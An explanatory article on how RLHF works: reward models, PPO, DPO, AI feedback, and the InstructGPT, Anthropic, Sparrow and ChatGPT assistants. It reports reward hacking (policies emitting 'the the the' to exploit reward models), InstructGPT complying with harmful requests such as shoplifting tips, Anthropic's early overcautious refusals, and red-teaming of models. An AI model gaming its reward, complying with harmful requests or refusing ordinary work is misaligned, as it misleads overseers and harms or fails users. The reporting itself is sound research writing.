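| Stage | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-3 and 12,725 prompts | Write a good answer to each prompt | An SFT model that answers requests |
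| Reward modelling | 33,207 prompts with 4 to 9 model-written answers each | Rank the answers | A reward model that can score any answer |
| Reinforcement learning | The SFT model, the reward model and 31,144 prompts | Nothing | The finished policy |

About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking. Most of the prompts for ranking, and all of those for reinforcement learning, came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. The first of these models had no customers yet, so contractors wrote prompts for it, and these still make up 89% of the supervised fine-tuning set. When labelling training data, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The finished model therefore reflects the judgements of a small group following particular instructions.

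### Supervised fine-tuning

This stage trains the model on the contractors' answers with the ordinary next-token loss. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through the data, although the loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one. The extra passes still raised the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the team used the reward model rather than the loss to choose the final SFT model. Reinforcement learning started from a slightly different version, trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

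### The reward model

As in OpenAI's earlier experiments, the reward model is a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into predicted choices. If $y_w$ is the answer that a person preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost, with scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

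where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Good scores are ones that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Treating the comparisons as independent, the probability of all the choices together is the product of these terms. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, to which each comparison contributes

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

This has the same form as the loss in pretraining, with a person's choice in place of the next token.

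Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.5 and 0.5. It then predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The loss is 0.313 if the person does and 1.313 if they choose the other answer. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so a choice that contradicts the scores changes them almost three times as strongly as one that confirms them.

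Rankings provide many comparisons at once. In a ranking of $K$ answers, the best one beats $K-1$ others, the next beats $K-2$, and so on, which adds up to

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs overlap heavily, since each of nine answers appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the reward model had to read each answer only once.

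To test how well reward models predict people's choices, the team divided the contractors into five groups and trained the models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% by those in the group left out. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

Since only the differences between scores matter, Ouyang and colleagues could shift every score by the same amount, and they chose the shift that made the contractors' demonstrations average zero. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size because training one with 175 billion parameters was less stable.

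### What the policy maximises

In the last stage, the policy $\pi$ writes answers to prompts and the reward model scores them. Training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first average is over answers that the policy writes itself. Its second term is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for giving its answers a higher probability than the SFT model does. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. Take an answer of 100 tokens, each 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model. The logarithm of the ratio is $100 \times \log 1.5 \approx 40.5$, so the charge is 0.81. On the reward model's scale, a lead of 0.81 means that people would prefer the answer about 69% of the time. The penalty keeps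 the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

The last term, weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$, is next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because their first RLHF models had gotten worse at some standard language tests.

### From a score to an update

Gradient descent can't work directly here. The policy produces an answer by drawing tokens at random, and a correction can't travel backwards through a random draw. Policy-gradient methods get around this with an identity. If $R(y)$ is the total reward for an answer, including the KL charge, then for a fixed $R$

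$$\nabla\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

because the gradient of $\pi$ equals $\pi$ times the gradient of $\log\pi$. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a program can estimate it by drawing some answers, scoring them, and changing the parameters in proportion to $R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Supervised fine-tuning also raises $\log\pi(y)$, but only for answers from the dataset, and always with the same weight. In reinforcement learning the weights differ, and a negative one makes an answer less probable.

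Raw rewards make these estimates noisy. If two answers score 3 and 2, both become more probable, and it takes many samples for the better one to become clearly favored. Subtracting the average of 2.5 gives weights of +0.5 and −0.5, so a single update makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. Such a weight is called an advantage, and it measures how much better an action was than expected. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

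### Spreading one score over many tokens

The reward model gives one score to a complete answer, but the policy generates one token at a time. If every token gets the same weight, training penalizes the harmless words around a wrong name as much as the name itself. These errors average out over many samples because the harmless words also appear in good answers, but learning is slower.

PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, assigns credit more finely. The KL charge is easy to divide, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The reward model's score arrives only with the last token. To spread it, PPO trains another network, the value function, to predict the final score from the text so far. The change in this prediction shows how much a token helped or hurt:

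$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V_t$ is the prediction before that token, and $V_{t+1}$ is the prediction after it. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit earlier tokens get for later changes.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the policy answers "It is Sydney", which gets a score of −1.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, and leaving out the KL charge, the advantages might be:

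| Token | Predicted score before | Predicted score after | $\delta_t$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Sydney | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| (end of answer) | −1.0 | −1.2 (actual score) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Most of the penalty falls on the word "Sydney." How well the penalty is assigned depends on the predictions of the value function, another large network that has to be trained. InstructGPT's value function had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. PPO needs four models: the policy, the frozen SFT model, the reward model and the value function.

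Simpler algorithms omit the value function to save memory. One of them, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. If three answers score 1, 2 and 6, their advantages are −3, −1.5 and 4.5. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so these methods assign credit less precisely than those with a value function.

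### PPO's clipped update

Producing answers is expensive, so it helps to make several updates from each batch. But the answers come from the policy as it was before those updates, and large changes based on old answers can ruin it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the change by maximising, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

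The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, as in InstructGPT, clipping limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nothing to gain by raising the probability further |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Nothing to gain by lowering it further |
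| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | The update still pushes the probability down |

The last row shows why the objective takes the minimum. Here a bad token has become more probable, perhaps as a side effect of another update. With clipping alone, the objective would be flat at this point, so it would provide no gradient to correct the error.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, mainly because the policy for one task ended up far worse than random.

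Those policies were tiny networks, and clipping probably matters less for language models. InstructGPT's training program drew 512 answers at a time, split them into eight groups and used each group for one update, so the policy never moved far from the version that wrote the answers. According to Manning's summary of Lambert's book, clipping often does little when there is only one update per batch, and the KL penalty dominates. Clipping compares the policy with its version from a few updates earlier, while the KL penalty compares it with the SFT model throughout training.

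### The best possible policy

Leaving out the pretraining term, one can work out exactly which policy maximises the objective. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, in this case the SFT model. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

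The denominator on the right would be a set of probabilities if it added up to one. Dividing by its sum $Z$ achieves this:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

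Suppose the SFT model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.9 and $0.1e \approx 0.272$, so the better answer's probability rises to $0.272/1.172 \approx 0.232$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the better answer's weight is $0.1e^4 \approx 5.46$ and its probability is 0.858. A weaker penalty lets the reward move the model further from the SFT model's probabilities.

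At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the better answer would take almost all the probability. The real model trained for only about 500 batches, so it probably stopped well short of this optimum. Both the penalty and the length of training therefore limit how much the policy changes. The formula also shows that reinforcement learning against this objective reweights answers that the SFT model could already produce. An answer with zero probability under the SFT model stays at zero, although a very unlikely one can become common.

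No one can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, answers of exactly 100 tokens alone would contribute $50{,}000^{100}$ terms.

### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid $Z$. They solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

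$Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the better answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.232 and the other's fell from 0.9 to 0.768. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.84 and −0.16, and their difference is 1, which is the original gap in reward.

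Any policy therefore implies a set of rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. Putting these implied rewards into the reward model's loss, and the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Training uses only the comparisons, the policy and the frozen reference model. There is no separate reward model or value function, and the policy doesn't generate any answers during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and falls to about 0.05 once the preferred answer's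 implied reward is 3 higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to about 6 billion parameters. In a film review task where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO got more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward. Since both methods have the same optimum, PPO must have failed to reach it. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker because the only PPO model in that comparison was a public one that did no better than its base model. The best of 128 sampled answers served as a rough substitute for PPO.

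PPO and DPO share an optimum in theory, but they can produce different models. PPO's reward model scores new answers as the policy changes, while DPO trains on a fixed set of answers that may be unlike those the policy now generates. DPO's loss also depends only on the relative probability of the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster.

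Lambert estimates that DPO achieves around 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, and writes that it dominated open models in 2024. He also describes an even simpler method, rejection sampling, which generates many answers, keeps those with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on them. He thinks reinforcement learning generally gives the best results, though the evidence is mixed.

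### Feedback from an AI

The reward model's loss works the same way whether people or a model make the comparisons. *Constitutional AI*, a December 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. People supplied 16 written principles, called the "constitution", and some worked examples.

Training began with an assistant that earlier RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it might name an app that could do it. Four times, the researchers had the model criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers to produce their SFT model.

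The SFT model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the prompt, both answers and a principle, such as one asking which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The question was multiple choice, and the label came from the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to options A and B. If it gives A a probability $p$, the loss for the reward model becomes

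$$-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B) - (1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

With $p = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. With a label of exactly 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, which encourages extreme scores. Bai and colleagues got much better results from the graded labels. When they had the feedback model reason step by step before answering, it gave nearly every choice a probability close to 0 or 1, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

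The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The reinforcement learning step was the usual one. The AI labels replaced only part of the human feedback, and people still chose the principles. AI feedback has since spread well beyond harmlessness, and Lambert says that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI.

### Is it really reinforcement learning?

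In August 2024, Karpathy argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that RLHF lacks what makes reinforcement learning powerful. He compared it with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played games, received a reward for winning and eventually surpassed the best human players. Training AlphaGo with RLHF would mean showing people pairs of board positions, asking which they liked better, and building a reward model from perhaps 100,000 answers. Such a model, which he calls a "vibe check", would measure what looks good to people instead of who wins. Worse, the program would soon find positions that are unlike any in the reward model's training data but score very highly by chance.

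Karpathy thinks language models have the same problem. A policy trained for too long may start answering prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores it highly. Developers can add such cases to the training data, but further training will lead the policy to others, so developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. He still considers RLHF useful, mainly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick the best of several.

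Others share his doubts. In a December 2024 interview with Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, the researcher Finbarr Timbers said that RLHF is great but not "true reinforcement learning", which he associates with discovering how to play a game from a blank slate. Lambert added that it seemed silly for developers to control the environment, which in RLHF is the reward model.

RLHF with PPO meets the definition of reinforcement learning. A policy acts and receives a reward, and PPO, which its inventors tested on robots and Atari games, makes well-rewarded actions more probable. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", after the problem of choosing between slot machines, because each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. Textbooks count bandits as a simple case of reinforcement learning.

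Karpathy's argument about the reward is harder to answer. The 2017 Atari experiments show that a policy can learn a game from a learned reward, but people kept supplying new comparisons as the policy improved, and the results on some games were poor. InstructGPT's researchers could also repeat the ranking and reinforcement learning stages, but most of their comparisons were of outputs from SFT models. DPO gives Karpathy some further support, because if a fixed set of comparisons and a classification loss can do nearly as well as PPO, trial and error can't be contributing much.

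The weakness lies in the reward, not the algorithm. RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* points out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same algorithms but replaces the reward model with a checking function. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that no one had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. Developers have since made RL with verifiable rewards a standard part of training for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. His other examples, such as summarising an article or telling a joke, still have no check of this kind.

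## What did the first assistants trained with RLHF show?

In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each described a general assistant trained with RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT came first, in March. The company's contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### How OpenAI tested InstructGPT

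For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues again used prompts from OpenAI's customers, but left out any customer whose prompts were in the training data. Most of the judges were contractors who had also labelled the training data, though OpenAI now asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt to put before each request that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the one that got the best scores from the reward model. With this prompt, GPT-3 still lost 71% of the time. InstructGPT's lead on the Bradley–Terry scale fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap.

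The test used prompts that customers had written for early InstructGPT models, so GPT-3 was at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

The small model probably won because it did what the customer asked, rather than because it knew more than GPT-3. It scored 25.8 BLEU translating from French to English, compared with 38.9 for the large GPT-3, and it picked the right continuation of a described scene 55% of the time, compared with 78%. The contractors also found that InstructGPT models followed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, about half as often as GPT-3.

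InstructGPT could also follow some kinds of requests that were rare in its training data. About 96% of the data was in English, but when the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one. GPT-3 instead produced three more story assignments. When the same request was in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often this happens.

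### What supervised fine-tuning and PPO each contributed

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with three trained versions: the SFT model, a model trained further with PPO, and a model whose PPO training also included next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the last of these. Contractors rated the SFT model above the prompted GPT-3, and the PPO models above the SFT model. Including the original training text made little difference to their preferences.

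InstructGPT beat the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time, slightly more often than it beat the prompted GPT-3, which should have been the weaker opponent. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the models is better established than the size of the gaps between them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because InstructGPT benefited from tens of thousands of rankings that the SFT model never trained on.

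These are the 175-billion-parameter models' scores on automatic tests. The TruthfulQA prompts included six sample questions and answers, and the other prompts had no examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true (%) | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| HellaSwag, continuing a scene (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
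| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

On TruthfulQA, nearly all of the PPO models' true answers were informative, compared with just over half of the SFT model's. However, trained classifiers did this scoring, and two of the test's creators, thanked in the paper's acknowledgements, pointed out that this scoring overstated the gains from PPO. When people judged the answers, InstructGPT was truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, although the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

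The lower half of the table shows what Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax, a loss of ability caused by training a model to behave as people want. PPO alone lowered the translation score by almost 15 BLEU points. Mixing in the original training text recovered about two thirds of that loss and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT also matched GPT-3 on SQuAD, though it stayed behind in translation and on DROP. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty as a simpler remedy, but even at a hundred times its usual strength, it didn't restore the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores.

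PPO doesn't deserve all the blame. On DROP, nearly the whole loss is already there in the SFT model. (PPO started from a slightly different SFT model, so the columns aren't exact before-and-after measurements.)

This training took far less compute than pretraining. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 and InstructGPT took 60, or about 1.6% of GPT-3's figure. Human feedback therefore helped OpenAI's customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

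### More obedient, not always safer

InstructGPT's results on toxic text depend heavily on the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models openings of varying offensiveness and scored the continuations with an automatic detector, from 0 to 1:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

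The training made the model better at following instructions, including bad ones. On two tests of social bias, it was no better than GPT-3.

InstructGPT also complied with harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave tips, whereas GPT-3 continued with similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. This resulted from the decision to put helpfulness first in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues call this compliance perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

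InstructGPT also accepted false assumptions in questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories and attributed some of them to experts. At other times, it hedged too much. When asked what a fast cannonball does to a pumpkin, it listed possible outcomes instead of predicting one. The researchers suspect that the hedging came from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

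### Whose preferences these were

The contractors often disagreed with each other, but OpenAI could afford only one judge for most comparisons. To check whether the models had learned only this group's preferences, the researchers hired other contractors who had produced no training data. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones, but they came from the same two agencies and judged the same kind of prompt.

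Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The contractors also had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts had wanted, since those customers didn't judge the answers. There is therefore strong evidence that a small group of paid judges liked InstructGPT's answers to requests much like those in its training, but much weaker evidence for other users and other kinds of work.

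### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Anthropic published in April 2022, describes models of up to 52 billion parameters that, unlike InstructGPT, were trained to refuse harmful requests. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Attacking a model in this way to find its faults is called red-teaming.

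The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 in red-teaming. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It started reinforcement learning from its earlier context-distilled model, without the fine-tuning on written answers that OpenAI had used.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, because a flat refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Reward models trained on both kinds learned when to favor each goal, and larger ones did so more easily. Even so, early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to almost anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's researchers traced this to their data. Red-teamers had always picked the worse reply, so the model learned what to avoid but not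 what a thoughtful refusal looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

Anthropic also kept collecting comparisons as the assistant improved. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the models roughly once a week and had workers compare replies from the new versions. Better models write better replies, so the new comparisons helped train the reward model to tell good replies from very good ones. To test whether this helped, the researchers trained two assistants on equal amounts of data, one using only comparisons from the original model and the other using a mixture that included comparisons from later models. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

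In Anthropic's experiments, the alignment tax depended on model size. Small models lost ability after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without examples in the prompt and about as well on tests with them. The larger models' results seem to contradict OpenAI's experience with PPO, but the two companies mostly used different tests, and Anthropic's didn't include translation, where InstructGPT's scores had dropped a lot. Both companies used HellaSwag, on which PPO lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model and RLHF raised the score of Anthropic's.

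Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Anthropic's researchers advise caution about this result, since many of the writers' questions were easy. In a tougher test, they asked the assistant whether five is greater than seven, and it said yes. The crowdworkers also weren't very reliable judges. They agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, and often preferred replies with broken web links.

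### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind tried to make the judging easier with Sparrow, an assistant for answering factual questions, built on the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues presented it in September 2022 in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Sparrow differed from the other two in two main ways.

Sparrow had 23 written rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Participants received one rule at a time, tried to make the model break it, and said whether they had succeeded. Raters agreed more when the questions were this narrow. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 when asked about specific harms and 0.37 when asked whether the same conversations were harmful in general.

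Sparrow could also search Google and show the passage it relied on next to its reply, so raters could check a claim against the passage without having to research it themselves.

One reward model predicted which reply people would prefer, and another predicted whether a reply broke a given rule. Training used both. In its strongest version, Sparrow also wrote eight candidate replies, four with search results and four without, and showed the user the one with the highest value of

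$$R = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{\bar s}}\,\left(p_1 p_2\cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $s$ is the reply's predicted preference score, $\bar s$ is the average score, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the reply follows rule $i$. A reply with an average preference score that is certain to follow every rule gets a combined score of 0.5. A reply that scores one point above average, but has only a 10% chance of following one of 23 rules and is certain to follow the rest, gets $0.731 \times 0.1^{1/23} \approx 0.66$ and ranks above the first. A likely breach of a single rule lowers a reply's combined score by only about a tenth, so Sparrow's adherence to its rules must have come in large part from its training.

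Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow remained weak on some rules, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues collected less data on these subjects to protect their raters' well-being. They also suspect that Sparrow could often find a web page to support a medical claim or even a stereotype.

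When Sparrow showed evidence, raters judged its reply plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Chinchilla, given only a prompt and the option to search, reached 70%, so search and prompting account for most of Sparrow's score. But Sparrow showed evidence for more of the questions that needed it (84% compared with 70%). A supported reply can still be false if the web page is wrong, so some of the researchers checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves. They rated about 80% of the replies true or mostly true.

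Following rules about individual replies didn't make Sparrow fairer overall. On questions about people that couldn't be answered from the text provided, reinforcement learning raised a measure of stereotyped answers from 0.05 to 0.10. Much of the increase seems to have come from the model becoming less willing to say "I don't know".

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), it is a sibling of InstructGPT. OpenAI used the same methods, with small changes to the data:

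1. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could look at suggestions from a model as they wrote.
2. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue, and used the result for supervised fine-tuning.
3. Trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked some of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them.
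4. Reward modelling and PPO followed as for InstructGPT, and OpenAI went through the process several times.

ChatGPT also started from a newer model, one in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. The announcement doesn't give the number of parameters, the amount of human data or any test against InstructGPT, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell from it how much the answers had improved.

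InstructGPT was trained to give one answer to each prompt, whereas ChatGPT was trained for conversation, in which users can object to a poor answer or ask for something different. OpenAI says the dialogue format lets ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. InstructGPT had been poor at the last two, as its answers to the questions about socks and shoplifting showed.

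Anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a web page. OpenAI called the release a research preview, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* described it as a test to gather user feedback. OpenAI also held a contest for useful feedback, with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid models.

OpenAI was fairly candid about ChatGPT's faults. The model could write convincing nonsense, and it might reply that it didn't know the answer to a question but then answer correctly when the user rephrased it. It usually guessed what an unclear request meant instead of asking. It was also wordy, partly because, according to OpenAI, its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

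## How much of a chat model's usefulness comes from RLHF?

When ChatGPT was released, OpenAI was already selling a model that followed instructions without any reinforcement learning. *update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects an earlier post that had treated this model, text-davinci-002, as a product of RLHF. According to OpenAI's description, relayed in a comment on the post, the company had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on model outputs that its labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI's table of models, which a blogger copied in *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), lists the two models as having "similar capabilities".

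OpenAI used human judgements of answers to train both models, but used reinforcement learning only for the second. Comparing them helps separate the effects of these two parts of RLHF, though it isn't a controlled experiment because OpenAI may have trained the models on different data.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it's right, a small number of good examples should be enough to teach that format.

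LIMA is a version of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without preference comparisons or a reward model. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 answers in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models.

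| Opponent | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, so the quality of the examples mattered more than their number.

The comparison with text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence about RLHF than it looks. OpenAI's model started from a different base, and Zhou and colleagues didn't train LLaMA with RLHF, so the test doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA. Human preferences also shaped LIMA's training examples. The researchers took top answers with a score of at least 10 from popular Stack Exchange questions, and picked stories from the most upvoted Reddit posts. OpenAI selected outputs for training text-davinci-002 in a similar way.

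LIMA was less dependable than a commercial assistant needs to be. It failed to do what the prompt asked in 6 of the 50 responses researchers checked, and it responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts.

### Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly. They had the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

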